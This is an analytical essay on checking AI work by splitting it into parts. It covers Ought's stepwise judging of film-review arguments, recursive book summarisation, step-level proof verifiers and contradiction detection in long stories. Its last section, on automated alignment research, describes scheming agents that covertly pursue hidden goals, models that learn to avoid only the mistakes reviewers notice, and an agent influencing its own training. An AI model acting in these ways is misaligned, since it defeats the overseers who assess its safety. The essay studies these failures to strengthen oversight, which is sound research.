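Each argument had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, quotations supported the claim directly, and at depth 2 there were subclaims in between. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Let $s_j$ be the resulting score of step $j$ and $\theta$ a chosen threshold. The claim passes if

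$$\min_j s_j > \theta.$$

Under this weakest-step rule, one weak step is enough to reject the claim, however strong the others are. The rule is safe when every step is certain, because the claim must then be true. The steps in these arguments were only likely, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of steps. Suppose a claim rests on three independent subclaims, each 80% likely, and is 90% likely if all three are true. Every step passes a threshold of 75%, but the chance that the whole argument holds is only $0.8^3 \times 0.9$, or about 46%.

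### Results that depended on the settings

The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements, of which 1,552 concerned the 207 steps of the depth-2 versions. At depth 0, where participants saw only the claims, the median estimate was 50%, and participants guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The first two rows include two arguments that had too few judgements for the depth-2 analysis.

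| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate the judges' performance, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 80%. The depth-0 row shows how much this helps, since even judges with no evidence reached perfect precision. Someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The small difference between depths 1 and 2 could easily be chance, and some depth-2 judges also had more text to read.

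At depth 2, a slightly higher threshold gave almost the same results, but two other settings did much worse:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The results were this sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. The settings that worked therefore relied on the most sceptical judge. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgement. Each depth-2 argument had about 32 judgements, so the best setting rejected a claim more or less whenever a single judgement was below 23%. It rejected all but one of the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

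I would therefore put little weight on the exact rates.

 The individual errors say more about what judges lose when they see one step at a time.

### Why false claims passed

For the error analysis, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Ought lists nine false claims that passed (its published rates for these settings imply eight) and 12 true claims that failed. Many of these errors had more than one cause. The last column sorts the causes into the categories introduced earlier.

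| Verdict | Cause | Claims | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passed | Judges overlooked that evidence was absent | 8 | Plain difficulty |
| False claim passed | A step was too complex | 8 | Plain difficulty |
| False claim passed | Quotations were ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Missing context or dispersed evidence |
| False claim passed | The claim was not clearly false | 3 | Doubtful label |
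| False claim passed | Rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Missing context, through the rebutter's mistake |
| True claim failed | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Mainly dispersed evidence |
| True claim failed | The claim was not clearly true | 5 | Doubtful label |
| True claim failed | The argument gave unclear evidence | 3 | Mistake in building the argument |
| True claim failed | The claim was poorly defined | 3 | Mistake in building the argument |
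| True claim failed | A subclaim was too specific | 3 | Mistake in building the argument |

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as other details in the review suggested, such as a character who had graduated from college. But a judge who saw only the quotations could reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers.

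In cases like this, the researchers write, a claim can seem more than 60% likely to someone who sees only the quotation and less than 10% likely to someone who has read the review. Sometimes the failure is one of missing context, which a quotation of about 300 characters would have supplied. In other cases the correction was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short rebuttal could contain it. Suppose a review has eight independent hints that a claim is false, and each lowers the claim's odds by 30%. Together they reduce its probability from 60% to 8%. A rebuttal with room for only one hint leaves it at 51%, which is still enough to pass.

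A judge who answers 60% in such a case has made no mistake. Two reviews could contain the same quotations, one about teenagers and the other about adults, so the truth of the claim is emergent when judges see only the quotations. The rebutter, who had read the whole review, was meant to prevent this by acting as an integration check, but could pass on what they knew only in short quotations. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), on automated fact-checking, uses the term "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim until one sees the context, but its proposed method does not solve the problem.

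Most of the false claims passed for a simpler reason. In another example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its controversial reception, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. No subclaim linked that excitement to the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

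The judges of this step had everything they needed to notice the gap, so a more careful judge could have rejected the claim without seeing the review. The rebutter could not help, because there was no passage to quote stating that these subclaims don't support that conclusion. Each of the nine false claims had at least one of the two plain difficulties in the table. Access to the review might still have prevented some of the judges' mistakes, since someone who knows that a claim is false doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument for it.

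Language models also have trouble noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and six models looked for errors in reasoning about images, and both found omissions the hardest type to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a model that approved a step in a mathematical proof even though the step proved a general claim for only one input. The same model approved a proof by cases that left out a case.

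### Why true claims failed

Some true claims failed because no short quotation could support them. One film review has a paragraph about Ruth, a decent woman who endures a series of small cruelties. She looks after an old racist at a nursing home, sits in traffic behind a truck that belches smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but a judge who sees only one or two of its sentences has little reason to conclude that the reviewer liked it.

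The evidence here is also dispersed, but the judges missed scattered signs that a claim was true, whereas in the high-school example they missed scattered signs that a claim was false. Lowering the threshold would let through more true claims, but also more false ones.

Legal scholars have had a similar problem with counting arguments. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), experts labelled court decisions as formalistic or not, meaning roughly whether the court kept to the letter of the law. They judged some decisions not formalistic overall, even though most of the arguments in them were formalistic. Some arguments matter more than others, and a court may criticise lower courts for excessive formalism in a decision that cites mostly statutes.

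Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures of true claims, so not all the failures were due to the division of the work.

### Would better arguments help?

Ought proposed several remedies, including deeper trees, rebuttals that make claims of their own, and quality control for claims and arguments, but had not tested any of them.

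Better rebuttals look like the most promising remedy for the false claims. In the Chinese example, a rebutter could have written that no subclaim specifies what excited the reviewer. In the high-school example, the rebutter could have claimed that the activists are adults and supported this with several quotations, which other judges would check. This rebuttal would have combined the scattered hints into one statement short enough for the judge of the main step.

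Experiments on debate give mixed evidence for this. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read arguments for competing answers, with snippets from the text, and then counter-arguments, but this did not help them answer the questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites promising early results from training language models to debate and judge on the same reading task. However, these judges saw both sides' arguments together, so the results don't show whether rebuttals would help someone who sees only one step.

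Deeper trees could divide the paragraph about Ruth into smaller inferences, but under the weakest-step rule, each added step gives judges another chance to reject a sound argument. If three items support each claim above the quotations, a tree has 4 steps at depth 2, 13 at depth 3 and 121 at depth 5, the depth that Ought hoped to reach. Suppose judges independently accept each sound step 90% of the time. A sound argument then passes 66% of the time at depth 2, 25% at depth 3 and almost never at depth 5. For 90% of sound depth-5 arguments to pass, judges would have to wrongly reject fewer than one sound step in a thousand.

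Deeper trees would therefore help only if the smaller steps were much easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) leaves open how far this holds for difficult AI safety research, where some of the smaller questions still require judgement and experts disagree on them. Quality control would remove doubtful claims and badly built arguments but would not give the judges more context.

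### Language models as judges

Most later comparisons use language models as judges, mostly on mathematics, and they tend to favour close attention to individual steps. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that saw a whole solution with models that judged each step after seeing only the steps before it. On competition problems, GPT-4o's verdicts on correctness matched human labels 82% of the time when it saw the whole solution and 92% when it saw only the earlier steps. Its verdicts on relevance and coherence hardly changed. Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding hindsight, since later steps can make an earlier one look justified.

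Removing irrelevant earlier steps can also help. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) showed models each step with only its premises, the earlier steps it depends on. On school-level problems, GPT-4o's average accuracy in classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. In solutions with wrong answers, it recognised 45% of the steps that were valid in themselves but relied on an earlier error, up from 13%. Weaker models, however, raised more false alarms. On correct solutions to the same problems, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 92% to 65%.

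This differs from what Ought did, because a model that has read all the earlier steps first selects the premises. The judge sees little, but something with a wider view has chosen what to show. Mathematics also makes the selection easier. If a step follows from its premises, nothing elsewhere in the proof can change that, whereas another sentence in a film review can overturn the natural reading of a quotation. (Machine-checked proofs rely on this feature of mathematics.)

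The weakest-step rule has also worked better with strong models than it did with Ought's judges. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. In one version, a model checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. A majority vote among repeated checks made almost no difference, because usually only a few find the error.

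The rule depends on objections being sound. Huang and colleagues examined 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5 had rejected, and found that nine contained critical errors the original graders had missed. Only two of the objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the smaller Qwen3-30B. A stated objection can also be checked. The judges of the film-review arguments wrote explanations too, but the rule used only their percentages, so a low percentage counted the same whether or not the judge had a good reason for it.

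Research-level proofs give weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested systems on 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. Two systems that judged each proof as a whole got an average of 16 and 15.3 right, and two that worked step by step both got 18, a difference of only two or three proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun asked it to find any flaws in the whole proof, although Sun suspects that it had learned from online discussions of these problems. Sun's stepwise system also rejected three valid proofs because they relied on specialist conventions that were not stated anywhere in the proof.

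Stepwise judging changes both how many verdicts a judge must give and how much the judge can see. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) varied only the number of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 assessed an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria, either all at once or in smaller groups, always with the full submission in view. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with experts was 0.60 for the single judge and 0.79 when the criteria were divided. Giving the single judge the same total computing budget as the divided judging did not help.

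Smaller groups were not always better. Agreement was 0.86 with 32 criteria per group but 0.73 with one criterion per group. Dividing the criteria also made no difference for simple fact checks or for strong models answering 22 questions about a clinical trial. At least some of the benefit of working in parts therefore comes from making fewer decisions at once, and an overseer can get that benefit without hiding any of the evidence.

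### When every step is sound

Judging each step more accurately still leaves some bad arguments undetected. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,598 answers that three fairly small models gave to questions that required combining several facts. Among the answers whose steps were all sound, 145 (7%) had reasoning that addressed the wrong question or did not establish the answer given. These 145 included 132 of the 484 wrong answers, so even a perfect judge of steps would have passed 27% of the wrong answers.

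One question was whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. The model correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. It then answered "Please Give". In 69 of the 145 responses, the answer contradicted the reasoning in this way. Another 51 addressed the wrong question, and 25 stopped before reaching an answer.

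Three existing tools that compare claims with evidence caught at most 11% of these failures when set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of the reliable answers. Chu and colleagues added two integration checks, one for whether the reasoning addressed the question and one for whether it established the answer. Each caught about 42% of the failures at the same rate of false alarms. Neither check required the evidence, because each covered only one connection. The judges of main claims in the film-review experiment already checked a connection of this kind, between the subclaims and the conclusion, so whether step-by-step judging misses such a failure depends on what counts as a step.

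Longer arguments have more connections, and there may be some that no one thinks to list. The system of AI agents for mathematics research described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) adds a verifier that reads the finished proof as a single argument. It looks for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections, missing cases, and conclusions that don't match the original problem. Several independent reviewers do this, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many of them approve it. A very long argument, though, may have a flaw that no reviewer can locate.

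*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar check. The system first compares each claim with separate chunks of a source, then with the entire source. The second comparison can find support spread over several chunks, or a passage elsewhere that resolves an apparent contradiction. The system uses the earlier verdicts only as hints about where to look, and must justify its second verdict from the full text.

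## Book summaries built from summaries of chapters

A film review takes a few minutes to read, so Ought could easily find people who knew the whole text to write the arguments and rebuttals. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) dealt with novels, using books that averaged over 100,000 words and took people more than 12 hours to read and another hour to summarise. The team trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and split both the writing and the judging of summaries into smaller tasks. The team describes the method as a form of recursive reward modelling, because summaries of small parts help a person judge the summary of a larger part.

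### How the tree worked

The procedure had four steps:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens.
2. The model summarises each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. They repeat this with up to eight summaries at a time until only one is left.

For an average book, the tree looked roughly like this:

| Level | Number of summaries | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed |
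|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Groups of passages | 20 | 10–13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Sections | 3 | Up to 8 group summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | The section summaries | 384 tokens |

The model writes the final summary from at most about 1,150 tokens, or 1% of the length of the book. At each level, its input also includes as many of the preceding summaries as will fit, which provide some context from earlier in the story but none from later.

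OpenAI paid labelers to supervise the training. They first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind they preferred. At every level, the labelers judged a summary only against the text that the model had summarised. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, so they judged without consulting the book. This made each judgement more than 50 times faster than reading and summarising a whole book.

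### The test on 40 new books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% a 5. Some human summaries also received a 5 or 6, but the human average was much higher than the model's.

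Labelers rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than those from any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, because the final summary reflects the errors of every level. The labelers also had different information, since those who rated the final summaries had read the book, while those who rated a separate task could not penalise a summary for something that a lower level had already lost.

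One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, rated 3, gave the main character's brother two names and two deaths, so he seemed to be two people. The merged biographies had the opposite error, making several people seem to be one.

### Where the errors came from

Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes that accumulated from one level to the next. The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. In a summary of *In an Instant*, rated 2, a character called Mo dies in a crash and later attends a wedding. In the novel, Mo's friend Finn dies and narrates the story as a ghost. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes like these, even with the same tree of summaries.

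Other errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Mystery novels pose the same problem when a detail in an early chapter becomes important only because of something revealed later, which the preceding summaries could not include.

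Evidence spread across a book is harder to preserve. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which many small details imply a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a major theme. Under their guidelines, labelers were supposed to penalise summaries that included small details unnecessarily, so a labeler who followed them would prefer a passage summary that left out a cold remark at dinner. If 30 passages each contain one such remark, labelers can judge all 30 passage summaries correctly and the book summary can still omit the resentment.

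Wu and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed. Connections between distant passages may have mattered. All six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings, and the parts of a history or memoir may depend less on one another than the parts of a novel do. But six books are weak evidence, and non-fiction may be easier to summarise for other reasons.

### Why judging the top level could not restore what was lost

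Two novels could produce the same section summaries even though a wife slowly comes to resent her husband in only one of them. The judge of the final summary receives the same text for both novels, so a given final summary will get the same rating whichever novel it describes. The resentment is therefore an emergent property for this scheme, and neither a more careful judge nor a better final summariser can recover it.

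Training on the final summary can reward the model for repeating a mistake. If a section summary contains the false marriage proposal, a final summary that repeats it matches its source, while one that correctly mentions a dance does not. A judge can sometimes notice an error, as when Mo attends a wedding after dying, but needs the book to know which statement to correct.

The training also did not reward the model for passing more information upwards. The model earned a separate reward for each summary, and no reward passed between levels. If a passage summary left something out and the final summary was poor as a result, the model received no penalty for the omission.

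Training on the higher levels did not improve the overall ratings of the final summaries, even though these often resembled lists of events and could have been made to read better. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary of that group, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the entire tree. The largest model became noticeably worse with further training on the entire tree.

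Training at the top could not repair omissions because the information was already lost, but this does not explain why the model got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their comparisons higher in the tree were less reliable. Only about a third of the training tasks involved original passages, although passages account for most of the tree. This may be why an earlier version lost some quality at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. But the final version was worse at every level, and the team could not rule out chance or a programming error.

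They also describe a version of the method that would address the cause. Labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, use the lower summaries as an aid, and consult the original text when necessary. This would add an integration check at every level. The team did not try this version, because their models could not read enough text at once and the labelers' work would have been harder.

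### Reading the whole book at once

Many models can now read an entire novel at once. This should prevent mistakes like the false marriage proposal, because the model has the rest of the chapter as context. But it may still miss a theme spread over 30 chapters, or leave it out as unimportant.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. The novels averaged 147,000 tokens, and each model could read more than 500,000. The researchers matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described and found that the models gave more weight to the ends of the novels than people did. In 2021, by contrast, OpenAI's labelers had noticed that their model focused too much on earlier material. Giving the ending more weight is not necessarily a mistake, but it shows that a model with access to every chapter may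 still treat them unequally.

Unlike a single reading, the tree often let a person trace a doubtful fact in a summary down through the levels to the original passage. Matching the summary's sentences to chapters afterwards could partly replace this. In Hicke and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 out of 100 at this matching, on a measure that combines missed and false matches. But the matches help a person check only what the summary includes.

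Existing tests of summaries have the same limitation. *LongNovel* (2026) presents a benchmark of summaries, some containing errors, of fiction passages up to 100,000 tokens long. Its eight types of error include wrong names, wrong order, false causes and invented events, but none is an omission. A judge could therefore get a perfect score without noticing that a major theme was missing.

Some omissions do leave a visible gap in the story. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, asked several models to shorten 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. An automatic detector found plot holes in 31% of the original tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries. The detector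 was often wrong, and the originals were presumably longer than the summaries, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the dragon example shows that a model can drop a necessary link even when it is given the whole story.

### Finding plot holes

Ahuja and colleagues also tested how well models detect plot holes. To create a plot hole, a model picks a fact from a story's first act and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Human reviewers confirmed that each combined story contradicted itself. Half of the stories in the main test were flawed and half were unchanged, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the share of stories that each judge classified correctly.

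| Judge | Short stories (average 731 words) | Longer stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| Comparison of every pair of sentences | 53% | 48% |

The best model did as well as people on short stories, but no model did much better than chance on the longer ones, even though all of them could read those stories in full. The longer stories are still far shorter than a novel. Giving o1 and o3-mini more time to reason helped little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

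The last row shows a purely local method. A small model looks at two sentences at a time and reports a plot hole if any pair seems contradictory. It almost never located the real error, because sentences that clash in isolation are often compatible in the story. A character who is alive in one sentence and dead in another may have died in between. When people made mistakes, they mostly overlooked details, while models misread motives, for example by treating a bluff as a contradiction, or lost track of how many characters were alive.

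### How far apart the contradictions lie

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied contradictions that models introduce when writing their own long stories. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker extracted suspicious statements, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of each contradiction. The table gives the average distance between the two sides, as a share of the story's length and in words for a 9,000-word story.

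| What the contradiction concerns | Average distance | In a 9,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,790 words |
| Dates and times | 29.7% | 2,670 words |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,290 words |
| Numbers | 23.8% | 2,140 words |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4% | 2,110 words |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 words |
| The narrator's point of view | 4.7% | 420 words |

Passages in OpenAI's tree were about 450 words long. Someone checking passages of that length one at a time might notice a sudden switch from "I" to "she", but would usually see only one side of each of the other contradictions.

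To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the checker found 55% of them. Two professional writers who were supposed to read every story in full found only 14–17% (the team gives both figures). This is weak evidence of how well careful readers would do. The writers earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were as long as others by the same model, each writer got through more than half a million words a day, so they must have skimmed. But an overseer with a lot of AI work to check may be under similar pressure.

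Estimates of how often models contradict themselves depend heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues' checker found 0.1 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used some of the same prompts with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and counted about 8 per 10,000 in stories by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference must come from the judge and its instructions. The older checker missed many errors, while the newer judge often reported one error under several headings and sometimes flagged consistent statements as errors.

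### Finding one contradiction and finding them all

Wan and Chen also tested their judge on much longer stories. They planted 120 explicit contradictions, with the two sides up to 101,000 words apart, and the judge found all of them. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. Distance alone therefore no longer stops a strong model from finding conspicuous contradictions, though the test did not cover subtle ones.

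But the judge missed some contradictions when it had to list all of them in a long story. It listed an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000 words. The number rose only two and a half times while the length rose fivefold, although there is no reason to think the longer stories were more consistent.

Wan and Chen's solution was to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge then has fewer decisions to make but still sees all the evidence, as when Akinwande and colleagues divided the criteria for a research replication. Wan and Chen used the method only to compare stories of different lengths, but an overseer could check all of a 100,000-word story by repeating it for each 10,000-word section. Each reading would start at the beginning of the story and could stop at the end of the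 section being checked, so the judge would read 550,000 words in total.

### Keeping a running record

A model that writes a novel chapter by chapter needs a way to remember what it has written. One method is a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after each chapter. The summary loses information much as OpenAI's tree does, because each rewrite can drop a detail that seems minor at the time but matters later. Exact facts can also change between versions.

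Wan and Chen's alternative, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record with three parts:

- **Characters:** where each one is, what they want, know and own, their relationships, and their physical and emotional condition.
- **Past events:** anything that could affect the plot later and is not already in the outline.
- **Open promises:** planted clues, unanswered questions and other matters that a later chapter has to resolve.

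After each chapter, the model adds or replaces entries and leaves the rest unchanged. It can also search and reread earlier chapters. At 100,000 words, a typical record by DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 12 characters, 158 past events and 9 open promises. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words for each method.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
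|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no real difference in short stories, where a summary can hold most of what matters, but it helped more in longer ones. A record can store exact facts word for word, such as names and what characters remember. In the longest stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced confusions over names by three quarters and contradictions in characters' memories by half.

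Access to the original chapters mattered at least as much as the record. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. The rate rose to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the ability to search, reread and correct earlier chapters. This supports the change Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, to use condensed text as an aid and return to the original when necessary.

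A record might also help with dispersed evidence. If the model updates its entry for a marriage after each small slight, the entry can accumulate the signs, much as a running total can show whether a long row of bits has an even sum. *Storyline Trees* (2026) describes another possible method for reading novels, a tree with scenes at the bottom and plotlines and themes above them. The tree could group signs of resentment from 30 chapters under one theme. Both methods require the model to recognise, when it first files a small sign, that the sign belongs to something larger.

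There is little evidence yet on whether records preserve such themes. Only one of the 19 error types in Wan and Chen's test clearly concerns something that disappears, which is a plot element that the story introduces and then abandons. In the longest stories, the record reduced these errors from 1.2 to 0.9 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Luna (1.94 against 1.90), even though the record included a list of promises still to keep.

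## A safety assessment assembled from many results

Combining sound parts wrongly matters far more when a developer must decide whether an AI system is safe to release than when a book summary leaves out a theme. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at UK AISI, examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on AI safety. One agent would help study whether its more capable successor is safe, the successor would do the same for the next agent, and so on.

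At each stage, the researchers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The researchers cannot safely release the agent to find out, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, measurements of the agent's internal activations, and experiments on other models. The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research tries to sabotage it.

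### Judgements that remain after splitting

Splitting the assessment into smaller questions still requires judgement. Suppose researchers train a model to misbehave and then test a method for detecting the misbehaviour. Someone has to decide how relevant the result is to the next agent, which may misbehave in a different way. A mistake could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment.

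Training could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but a developer who releases a scheming agent may discover them too late.

AI agents have done useful safety research where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they reduced ten known failures in AI models, all measurable with benchmarks or automated audits, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The paper warns that these results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

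### Ten studies and one assumption

The UK AISI researchers describe ten papers that each give evidence that an agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared theory could matter. Suppose the agent is dangerous, and each of ten studies has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

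$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that half of each study's errors come from one shared assumption. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, in which case all ten studies miss the danger. If it is true, each study misses the danger independently with probability $t$. For each study's total to remain 10%, we need $0.05 + 0.95t = 0.1$, so $t \approx 0.053$. The chance that all ten miss the danger is then

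$$0.05 + 0.95\,t^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

This is 500 million times the figure for independent studies. The table shows the effect on an assessment, assuming the agent had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the studies, no study finds a danger, and the studies never raise false alarms.

| Evidence | Chance that every study misses a danger | Chance that the agent is dangerous after all |
|---|---|---|
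| One study | 10% | 2.4% |
| Ten independent studies | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten studies with the shared assumption | 5% | 1.2% |
| A hundred studies with the shared assumption | 5% | 1.2% |
| Ten studies with the shared assumption and one without it | 0.5% | 0.12% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind achieve almost nothing, while one study that does not need the assumption reduces the risk tenfold.

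Reviews of the individual studies are the same whether or not the studies share the assumption. Each reviewer sees a sound study that found no danger, and correctly reports a 10% chance that the study missed one. The overall risk is therefore an emergent property for an overseer who receives only these verdicts. The overseer also needs to know what the studies have in common, as with the two encryption systems that might use the same key.

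An overseer who knows nothing about the dependence between the studies can still use a worst-case bound. The chance that all ten miss the danger can't be higher than the chance that a particular one misses it, so it is at most 10%. This bound is safe, but the other nine studies do not lower it.

Checking pairs of studies for dependence is not always enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Suppose three studies each miss a danger half the time, and the number that miss it is always odd. Any two of them both miss it a quarter of the time, just as independent studies would. But all three also miss it a quarter of the time, while three independent studies would all miss it only an eighth of the time. Dependence can also appear suddenly, for example if a new agent learns to influence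 its own training and every study that assumed it could not may fail at once.

### How often AI systems err together

Studies can share errors because the same AI model produced them, because their human reviewers have the same biases, or because they use the same methods. The best measurements of shared errors come from AI models answering questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and measured the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors. They then estimated how many independent judges $n$ correlated ones are worth:

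$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The main group had ten judges: five small models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not make the errors noticeably more independent.

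However, more independence did not always produce better decisions. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide about an average error rate, but doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

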